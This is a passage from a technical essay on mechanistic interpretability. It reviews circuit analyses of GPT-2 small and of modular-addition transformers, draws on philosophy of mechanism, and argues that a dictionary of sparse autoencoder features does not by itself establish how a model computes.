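Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads pass to one another. The S-inhibition heads could be using the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This caused at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly send a pointer to an earlier position.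 Finding both the name and its position in the stream would not have shown which one the S-inhibition heads were using.

The name movers, by contrast, copy names. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a name mover writes, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

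#### Testing the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues ablated each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output on sentences with three different names. They left the MLPs unchanged. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. This percentage is not quite faithfulness as defined in the formula above, because they did not subtract a fully ablated baseline.

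A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did better on this test, coming within 0.1 of the full model, but it was less complete. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the whole model still perform about equally well after the same set of heads is removed from both. The smaller circuit often failed to meet this standard because it lacked the model's replacements for the removed heads.

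Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to break down, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. They suggest that this redundancy may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A researcher who judged the name movers only by the effect of removing them would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

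Even the circuit of 26 heads isn't complete by Wang and colleagues' standard. It passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and they usually could not explain them. They also did not work out how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend, or what the MLPs contribute. The model could do without almost any single MLP, but it failed when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

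The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted another mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

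#### How the ablation method changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers do the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, individual edges, or whole paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activation, such as zero, noise, an average or the activation from another prompt
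- which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and no two had made the same choices. They found that circuits' scores were highly sensitive to changes that look minor.

The choice of prompts to average over matters because averaging removes only the information that varies across them. In every sentence of the indirect object task, one name occurs twice. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over those sentences, the ablated heads' activations would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, and a circuit could have scored well without detecting the repetition. They averaged over sentences with three different names to avoid this. Miller and colleagues argue that the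 choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

It also matters whether researchers ablate nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues specified which heads connect to which, but tested faithfulness by ablating whole heads. The 26 remaining heads could still exchange information along any connection, including those outside the proposed circuit. The 87 per cent figure is therefore better evidence for their choice of heads than for the connections between them. The evidence for the connections comes mainly from path patching. Testing them all at once would require ablating every edge outside the circuit, as Miller and colleagues do.

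### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came closer to explaining a complete network. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around at 113 like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113.

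The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By analysing the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

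1. The embedding represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It uses several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these values into the cosine and sine of the sum, as in the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for all frequencies. The total is highest when c is the correct answer.

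The network they studied most closely relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single cosine hardly distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one, so the network needs more than one frequency. For 55 + 71, the correct answer 13 scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4.

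#### What the weights showed

Finding sines and cosines in a network's activations does not show that the network uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the matrix that connects the neurons to the logits. They could reproduce it from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. The network therefore computes its logits from the quantities that step 2 of the algorithm produces.

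Their ablations supported this reading. When they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations, the network's loss fell by half. Removing only those directions made the network do worse than uniform guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent, and accuracy didn't change.

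Knowing the algorithm also let them follow its development during training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five important frequencies, and how much worse each version did without those frequencies. The algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs didn't jump until after about 9,400, when the network was losing the weights it had used to memorise the training examples. The apparently sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

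Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

#### How the MLP does its part

Nanda and colleagues identified what went into the MLP and what came out, but they did not explain how it computed one from the other. The identity in step 2 requires multiplication, but a ReLU neuron only computes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero.

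*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap for a closely related type of network, which adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both inputs. Zhong and colleagues had already shown that transformers can learn different algorithms for modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises them as a "clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock face, and a "pizza" algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the clock algorithm, and the networks Yip and colleagues studied use the pizza algorithm.

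In the pizza algorithm, the network places a and b on a circle, as before, but then takes the midpoint between them. Seen from the centre of the circle, the midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. The MLP has to double this angle to get w(a + b). Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

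with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ. The neuron computes the ReLU term, and its output weight for answer c supplies the other cosine. The product gives the height of one narrow rectangle under the curve, and adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the whole area. The right-hand side is the same function of c that the clock algorithm uses to score the answers.

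The weights fit this account closely. The integral requires the angle in a neuron's output weights to be twice the angle φ in its input weights, and in the trained network the ratio was almost exactly two. The neurons' angles were also spread fairly evenly around the circle, which is needed to approximate the integral well. Yip and colleagues confirmed the result in another 150 transformers. They also used the integral to calculate a limit on the MLP's error without running the MLP on every possible input.

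The theory also explained why the network uses extra frequencies, twice as high as its main ones. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal. Yip and colleagues found that the higher frequencies compensate for this.

#### Features and computational primitives

Researchers sometimes define features as a network's computational primitives, meaning the basic quantities and operations of the algorithm it runs. Modular addition shows that a feature can be correct and useful without being a computational primitive. Sines and cosines accurately described the MLP's input and output before anyone knew how the MLP worked, and several mechanisms would have fitted that description. The MLP could have stored a separate result for each pair of inputs. It could have multiplied using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,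 with ReLU neurons approximating the squares by straight-line segments. In the pizza networks, it turned out to be approximating an integral. A dictionary containing every sine and cosine would not have been enough to identify which mechanism the MLP used.

Features can also divide inputs into categories that the network doesn't use, as the "blue square" feature would in a network that processes colour and shape separately. A feature for each combination would correctly predict the network's answer on every combination in the data. But if the network received a green triangle for the first time, these features couldn't be used to predict its answer, whereas someone who knew how the network worked could predict it.

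Taken to its limit, this approach produces a list with one entry per input. For addition modulo 113, the list would have 12,769 entries and would be right every time. Yip and colleagues say such a list gives no understanding of how an MLP works. They measure understanding by how little computation it takes to check an explanation, and checking the list takes as much computation as running the MLP on every input.

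Dividing inputs into cases can still be valuable. If a network behaves consistently within each case, researchers can test a few examples from each instead of every input. A list of cases is also sometimes the right explanation. A model that answers questions about people's birth dates has probably memorised them one by one, because no rule would let it derive them, so a separate feature for each date could be close to what the model uses.

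## What makes a description a mechanistic explanation

In the natural sciences, too, we can predict something without being able to explain it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that we can predict sunny weather from a barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the weather. Ptolemy's system of circles predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody believes it explains why they move.

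Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues that the difference has practical consequences, because someone who knows how a system works can predict what it will do after a change. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to avoid the trap by inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept following this rule when Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, which suggests they didn't understand what the trap did.

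### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. Organisation covers where the parts are, how they are oriented, and the order and timing of their activities.

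Their main example is the way a nerve cell loses its resting charge. The inside of a resting cell is negative relative to the outside, and the cell's membrane contains protein channels for sodium ions. The process has four steps:

1. A change in voltage spreads along the cell and repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of the channel.
2. This part rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
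3. The protein bends and moves hairpin-shaped parts into the pore, where their charges make the channel selective for sodium.
4. Positively charged sodium ions flow into the cell, which makes the inside less negative and eventually positive.

Someone who knew only that the channel was involved could not explain why it opens or why it lets in sodium. In a diagram of a mechanism, such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. Machamer and colleagues hold that an explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify the activity between two steps.

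Several recent works apply this view to neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) starts from a similar definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a structure performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The pair of attention heads behind induction fits this definition. The parts are the two heads, and their operations are attending and copying. Their organisation is the order of the layers and the match between what the first head writes and what the second reads.

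Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use four conditions to separate mechanistic interpretability from other ways of interpreting a network. A mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, trace a chain of causes, and be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this chain as continuous and step by step, in contrast to statistical correlations and general laws.

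SAE features do not easily meet the condition about real entities, because they belong to a network separate from the model. An explanation based on them arguably refers to something real in the model only if the model uses their directions.

### Intervening in both directions

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there are mechanisms for things a worm does, such as backing away from a touch, but no mechanism of the worm itself. Likewise, a feature may belong to a language model's mechanism for adding numbers but not to its mechanism for completing rhymes.

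In a book of 2007, Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and setting off the behaviour should change the part. Craver and colleagues now divide the test into three experiments, which they illustrate with the worm *C. elegans* and one of its touch-sensitive neurons. Each experiment has a counterpart for SAE features:

| Experiment on the worm | Counterpart for an SAE feature |
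|---|---|
| Tap the worm's head and record the neuron | Give the model a prompt that produces the behaviour and record the feature |
| Disable the neuron, tap the head, and see whether the worm still backs away | Ablate the feature on the same prompt and see whether the behaviour persists |
| Stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs away | Steer with the feature on another prompt and see whether the behaviour appears |

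Craver and colleagues add that the part's activity has to match across the experiments in both kind and strength. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of the neuron can kill it. But brushing doesn't make the neuron fire fast enough to kill it, so the two findings don't describe a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons.

Steering experiments often fail this matching condition. In one described by Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic clamped a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, Claude 3 Sonnet then suggested walking across a bridge, whereas before it had just suggested walking. The strengths don't match because the feature never reaches that value when the model ordinarily gives directions.

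A part that passes all three experiments at matching strengths very probably belongs to the mechanism, but a part that fails one of them may still belong. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys. Both are parts of the mechanism that regulates the concentration of the blood, but removing one has no effect on this regulation because the other compensates. The backup heads in GPT-2 small hid the contribution of the name movers in the same way.

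This makes it difficult to rule anything out. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall an example from Craver's book. Blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks. Craver excluded it from the mechanism because people can still perform a task without the increase. But the same argument would exclude a kidney. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the newer test can show that something is a component of a mechanism, but not that it isn't.

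They also object that the newer test gives up Craver's original aim, which was to describe a special, non-causal relation between a whole and its parts. The three experiments test only for ordinary causal relations between an input and an output. This objection matters less in neural network research, since ablation and patching are meant to find ordinary causes.

### How something could work and how it does work

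You can multiply numbers with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Most people don't multiply this way. Craver uses the example to distinguish "how-possibly" models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the ones that actually produce it.

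Addition in language models raises the same problem. In an overview from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Researchers who studied the same task with transcoders found features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, but did not recover the helix. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders may reproduce a model's outputs prompt by prompt without reflecting the overall structure of its representations. If the evidence for the helix is right, the lookup table is a how-possibly model of the addition.

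An explanation can also be accurate in what it describes but leave out important steps. Craver calls this a mechanism sketch. He warns that words such as "encode", "represent", "process" and "inhibit" can hide the gaps. These filler terms give only an illusion of understanding unless everyone remembers that they stand for something still to be discovered, or researchers can replace them with a known activity.

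In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations from which one can derive many electrical properties of nerve cells in many species. But they insisted that they had not explained the nerve impulse, because they had only a sketchy understanding of what happened in the membrane. Later researchers filled in the details of the mechanism. By this standard, "this feature represents uncertainty" is at most a sketch, because it doesn't specify which part of the model computed the uncertainty, which parts use it, or how.

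### A definition from machine learning

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that has four properties:

- It is localized, meaning that it points to particular components or features.
- It is compositional, so the pieces fit together into a circuit.
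- It makes correct predictions on new examples.
- Researchers can test it by changing the variables and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Zhao notes that this excludes several familiar tools when used on their own. A linear probe, for example, may detect a concept that the model never uses. Zhao describes an SAE as a "feature proposal" and asks three questions about it: whether it reconstructs the activations sparsely, whether its features have coherent meanings, and whether editing them changes the model's behaviour as predicted. The third question is the hardest, and Zhao argues that answering it is what makes a dictionary mechanistic evidence.

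The four properties overlap with the philosophical account. Localized components correspond to entities, composition corresponds to organisation, and both accounts rely on interventions. The main difference concerns activities. Zhao's definition requires causal pathways but doesn't explicitly require an account of how each component turns its input into its output. A graph with the right nodes and effects might therefore satisfy the definition even if the operation inside each node remained unknown, which Machamer and colleagues would count as a gap.

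### What "reasoning" adds

Many mechanisms in a language model, such as one that closes a bracket, involve no reasoning. A reasoning mechanism derives an intermediate conclusion from the input, then uses that conclusion to reach the answer. The same operation should also work on new content; otherwise the model may have stored the answer.

One example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which Lindsey and colleagues discuss. A model could complete it using a lookup table that maps "Dallas" directly to "Austin". This lookup would be a mechanism, and describing how the model finds the entry and reads out the answer would fully explain it. But the model would derive no intermediate conclusion, and it would fail on any city without an entry.

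A model could also infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt through Gemma-2-2B and found that features for Texas became active before features that promote the answer "Austin". They also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the inference with something closer to a lookup.

To find out how much the model relies on the inference, one could replace its representation of Texas with one of California and leave "Dallas" in the prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that the inference adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. After the replacement, the inference adds 3 to "Sacramento" instead, while the shortcut still adds 2 to "Austin", so the model answers "Sacramento". If the inference added only 2 and the shortcut added 3, the model would still answer "Austin" after the replacement,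 even though it used the intermediate conclusion. Researchers therefore need to look at the change in the logits as well as the final answer.

This two-step inference may well be just two lookups, one for the state and one for its capital, but the model still has to use the result of the first as the input to the second. It also has to be able to do this with new content. A model that has learned which state a city is in and, separately, what that state's capital is should be able to combine the two facts even if no training text ever did. A single prompt can't show whether it can. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of the active features on one prompt as an "execution trace", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y.

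A feature that fires on the word "therefore" may detect it very reliably, and steering with the feature may make the model write "therefore" more often. But the word only marks a conclusion, and it appears after both valid and invalid arguments. The feature therefore doesn't represent a particular conclusion that researchers could swap for another, as they can swap Texas for California. It could still be part of a reasoning mechanism if, for example, a later attention head used it to find the sentence that contains the conclusion. To show this, researchers would have to identify that head and test whether its attention depends on the feature.

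### The case for calling a feature a mechanism

There are good arguments for the looser usage. If a feature passes all three of the experiments that Craver and colleagues describe, at matching strengths and on many different prompts, it has a stable causal role and counts as a component of the mechanism. Scientists also often name a process by its most important part. They say that the heart pumps blood, that a channel gates sodium, or that penicillin cures pneumonia, and this isn't generally seen as confusing a part with a process.

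Critics also can't fairly demand a complete explanation. Craver considers an ideally complete description of a mechanism too unwieldy to be useful. Machamer and colleagues observe that every field stops at some level, and molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to quantum physics. Critics can't appeal to a strict definition of "mechanism" either, because philosophers of mechanism have generally avoided giving one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Identifying a key part may also be enough in practice. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour may only need to know which feature to ablate.

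Naming a part doesn't explain how it operates or how it is organised. Machamer and colleagues write that pneumonia is cured by what penicillin does, and that the heart's function is to pump blood and so, with the rest of the circulatory system, deliver oxygen and nutrients. "The heart pumps blood" works as shorthand because anyone can look up how the chambers, valves and vessels do it. For most SAE features, nobody has worked out the corresponding details.

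We can know that part of a network has a stable causal role without knowing which algorithm the network uses. Ronge and colleagues quote an example from Freiesleben, in which part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. The MLP in a modular addition network could meet both conditions whether the network used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or some other method.

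A field can reasonably stop explaining at some level, but Machamer and colleagues say that it stops at components it accepts as fundamental or regards as unproblematic for its purposes. Chemical bonds have that status in molecular biology. SAE features don't have it yet, because training with a different random seed can produce different features. A feature with a stable causal role can therefore be called a component of a mechanism, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the mechanism itself.

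### Five claims about a feature

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by stating which of five claims they are making. The claims below run from weakest to strongest, with a feature labelled "Texas" as the example.

1. The feature detects X. It is active when the text concerns Texas and inactive when it doesn't, including on examples that researchers chose to mislead it.
2. Changing the feature changes the output. Increasing its activation makes the model more likely to answer "Austin", though perhaps only at strengths that never occur naturally.
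3. The model normally uses the feature for this behaviour. The feature is active on ordinary questions about Dallas, and changing it within its usual range shifts the logits as predicted.
4. The feature is a node in a tested circuit. Researchers have found what activates it and what reads it, tested those connections, and measured how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.
5. Researchers can explain how the model computes each step. They can show how the weights turn "Dallas" into Texas, and how Texas then raises the logit of "Austin".

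Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the next. Zhao notes that steering may bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate a feature, so a strong steering result can establish the second claim without establishing the third. The fifth claim doesn't imply reasoning either, since researchers could explain every step of a lookup table.

Detailed circuit analyses can also fail to establish the fifth claim. Wang and colleagues did not establish it for some of the attention heads in their circuit. Yip and colleagues came much closer to establishing it for the MLP in a modular addition model.

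## Why a dictionary of features does not fix a mechanism

One can write the step from a dictionary to a mechanism as an argument with three premises:

1. The SAE finds directions that people can interpret.
2. These directions are variables the model uses.
3. Anyone who knows which variables a model uses knows how it computes its answers.

If all three premises were true, labelling the features would explain the model. The premise about interpretability is largely true of published SAEs, although people can label features of random networks too. The other two are more doubtful, and the last one fails even for a perfect dictionary.

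### One dictionary, three models

Suppose that a language model's residual stream contains four variables, each of which is normally 0 or 1:

- D is 1 if the prompt names Dallas.
- H is 1 if the prompt names Houston.
- T is 1 if the prompt concerns Texas.
- K is 1 if the prompt asks for a state's capital.

An SAE has found all four, with correct labels and no reconstruction error. To keep the example small, prompts mention Texas only by naming one of the two cities, and they never name both. T is therefore 1 whenever D or H is 1, and 0 otherwise. The later layers could compute the logit of "Austin" in any of these ways:

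Model 1: 10·ReLU(T + K − 1)

Model 2: 10·ReLU(D + K − 1) + 10·ReLU(H + K − 1)

Model 3: 10·ReLU(D + K − 1) + 10·ReLU(H + K − 1) + 10·ReLU(T + K − 2)

Model 1 gets the answer from the state. Model 2 stores a separate answer for each city. Model 3 does the same, but it also has a path from T that does nothing on natural prompts, where T + K is never more than 2.

On every natural prompt, the three models give the same output: 10 if the prompt names a city and asks for the capital, and 0 otherwise. Their activations are also the same, so an SAE would learn the same dictionary from each. Changing the variables by hand tells the models apart:

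| Prompt | Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, capital | None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dallas, capital | Ablate T | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dallas, capital | Ablate D, leave T at 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No city, capital | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No city, capital | Steer T to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No city, capital | Steer T to 2 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The difference matters for new inputs, which show that only Model 1 has a reasoning mechanism. Suppose we invent a town and state in the prompt that it is in Texas, and the earlier layers set T to 1. Model 1 will answer "Austin", but the other two will not, because they have no entry for the town.

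Four on/off variables have 16 possible combinations, and natural prompts produce only six of them. Even if the only possible outputs were "Austin" and "not Austin", each of the other ten combinations could produce either one, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules would fit every natural prompt. An intervention at normal strength tests one of the missing combinations. For example, ablating D on the Dallas prompt and steering T to 1 on the prompt without a city both produce T = 1 and K = 1 with no city, which is why those two rows of the table agree.

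The three models could each use all four variables and still compute the capital in different ways. Suppose they all also use T when asked which state a city is in, and D and H when asked for a city's mayor. This change answers the possible objection that the example breaks the premise about use instead, because Model 2 doesn't use T in the original version.

Real text varies more than these prompts, and that variation can separate some of the models without any intervention. For example, a prompt that asks for "the capital of Texas" without naming a city would separate Model 1 from Model 2, so it is good practice to look for prompts that break up a correlation. But varied text resolves an ambiguity only if it includes prompts on which the models behave differently. It can't reveal the extra path in Model 3, because no text pushes T above 1.

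Model 1 is simpler, with one ReLU instead of two, but that isn't enough reason to prefer it, because trained networks don't reliably use the simpler mechanism. On the real version of this prompt, Gemma-2-2B appears to use both an inference through Texas and a more direct path from Dallas.

The weights would settle the question, since they show whether the neuron that promotes "Austin" reads T or D, but the dictionary doesn't include the weights that read the stream. A defender of the premise could therefore fall back on a weaker claim, that knowing the variables makes the computation much easier to find. This is plausible, and the toy models support it, because a few experiments on four labelled variables were enough to tell the models apart. But it would make the dictionary only a useful first step, and the computation would still have to be found.

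### What ablation and steering each test

Ablating a feature tests whether the model depends on the value that feature has on an ordinary prompt. In the toy models, ablating T gives the right answer every time. In a real model, ablation can miss a variable if another component takes over its role, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did when the name mover heads were ablated.

Steering tests whether a feature has any path to the output. Setting T to 2 raises Model 3's output from 0 to 10, although T never leads to "Austin" on a natural prompt. Setting T to 1 leaves the output at 0.

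### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching can activate an unused path even without extreme values. They studied patching along a single direction, which replaces an activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the model's output equals the second number. The first number differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second determines the output but is the same on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

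Now we patch from A into B along v = (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the two directions. The strength along v is 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B, a difference of 1.41. The patch therefore adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1) to the activation on B, which becomes (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, as if v carried the difference between the prompts. But copying the whole activation from A gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. The patch has created a variable by converting a difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which does but was 0 on both prompts.

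The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search an MLP's hidden layer for a direction that changes the answer when patched. The direction they found seemed to encode the position of the names, although this MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. The direction's effect on the logit difference was 46.7 per cent, compared with −8 per cent for the whole MLP. Hidden layers are particularly prone to this problem because they are wider than the MLP's output, so many of their directions do not affect that output.

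Alternatively, the model may use both halves of v, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP between two components that exchange a feature. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that other researchers dispute this interpretation, and offers a test that doesn't depend on it. The paper proves that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the rest is the direction (0.71, −0.71). Patching along it adds (1, −1) and lowers the output by 1, so the two effects cancel.

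Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how researchers search for directions. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects even after they exceed what the model itself produces. On movie reviews processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, patching one learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole review. When the direction was instead trained to match the effect of replacing the whole review, most of the excess disappeared.

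SAEs are less exposed to this problem than the methods in these experiments. Their training ignores the model's output, so it doesn't select for directions like v, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches in an MLP. They found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the position of the names and passed further tests of its role. Still, a researcher who tries thousands of SAE features and reports the one with the largest steering effect is also selecting for effect. It would be useful to compare that effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.

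### What activations cannot reveal about effects

Showing that a model uses SAE features requires evidence from interventions, but researchers usually choose which features to steer or ablate by looking for activations that correlate with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such observations do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

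Let x be an activation and F(x) the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Natural prompts produce only some of the possible values of x. Take one of them, x₁, and choose a vector z at right angles to every difference between natural activations. Then define a second model:

G(x) = F(x) + z·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every natural activation, so F and G give the same output on natural prompts. Any statistic computed from the activations and outputs, including correlations and regression coefficients, is therefore the same for both. But if an intervention changes x by u on average, its average effect in G differs from its average effect in F by z·u. If u is not a combination of naturally occurring differences, we can choose z to make z·u any number, so the observations can't determine the size or even the sign of the effect.

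In the Texas example, D + H − T is zero on every natural prompt, so adding c(D + H − T) to Model 2, for any number c, doesn't change its natural outputs. Ablating T on the Dallas prompt raises D + H − T from 0 to 1, which adds c to the output. The logit of "Austin" then falls from 10 to 0 if c = −10, as in Model 1, and rises from 10 to 20 if c = 10.

Researchers who have the model can still find these effects by computing the gradient of its output with respect to the activation, which directly gives the effect of a small change. The proof also covers only changes outside the space spanned by natural differences. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven evaluation prompts per group. The differences among eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, and in the median case almost all of a steering change lay outside them. A large body of text would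 cover many more dimensions.

However, covering more dimensions doesn't remove the problem of correlation. Suppose the stream holds two copies of the same number and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first copy predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing the first copy alone has no effect.

#### The "Turkish" example

Guo and colleagues compared regression and gradients on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks that included factual recall, arithmetic and indirect object identification. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks features by statistical importance selected 39 for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activations four times as much as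 ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. A gradient calculation came close to predicting both results.

Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Better evidence comes from all the single-feature ablations that had some effect, where gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and linear probes in only 17 to 35 per cent.

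The probes score worse than a coin toss, partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. They read a feature only at the last token, so they predict no effect for a feature that never fires there, even though the ablation removed features at nearly every position. Mostly for this reason, the gradient predicted a non-negligible effect but the probe predicted almost none for about a third of the selected features on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. When Guo and colleagues averaged the activations over positions, most of these near-zero predictions disappeared, but the probes still overstated the effects overall.

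The choice of method also affected which features a researcher would pick. The team steered each candidate feature by its highest observed activation and checked which method had put the most effective one first. Across the four models, gradients put it first in 16 of 28 cases, the statistical ranking in three and the probes in one. But at five times the maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

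A correct gradient still doesn't identify the mechanism. On the Dallas prompt, it would show that Model 1's output depends on T, but not how the earlier layers computed T. Guo and colleagues likewise distinguish the effect of one intervention from the broader question of whether a feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or is necessary or sufficient for it.

### Features that fire on a single word

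Some of the best evidence that models use SAE directions comes from very simple features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on one word and its variants. The obvious test of such a feature is to ablate it and measure the change in that word's logit. They compared each feature with a random one from the same SAE with a similar average activation. In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, ablating the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the random ones.

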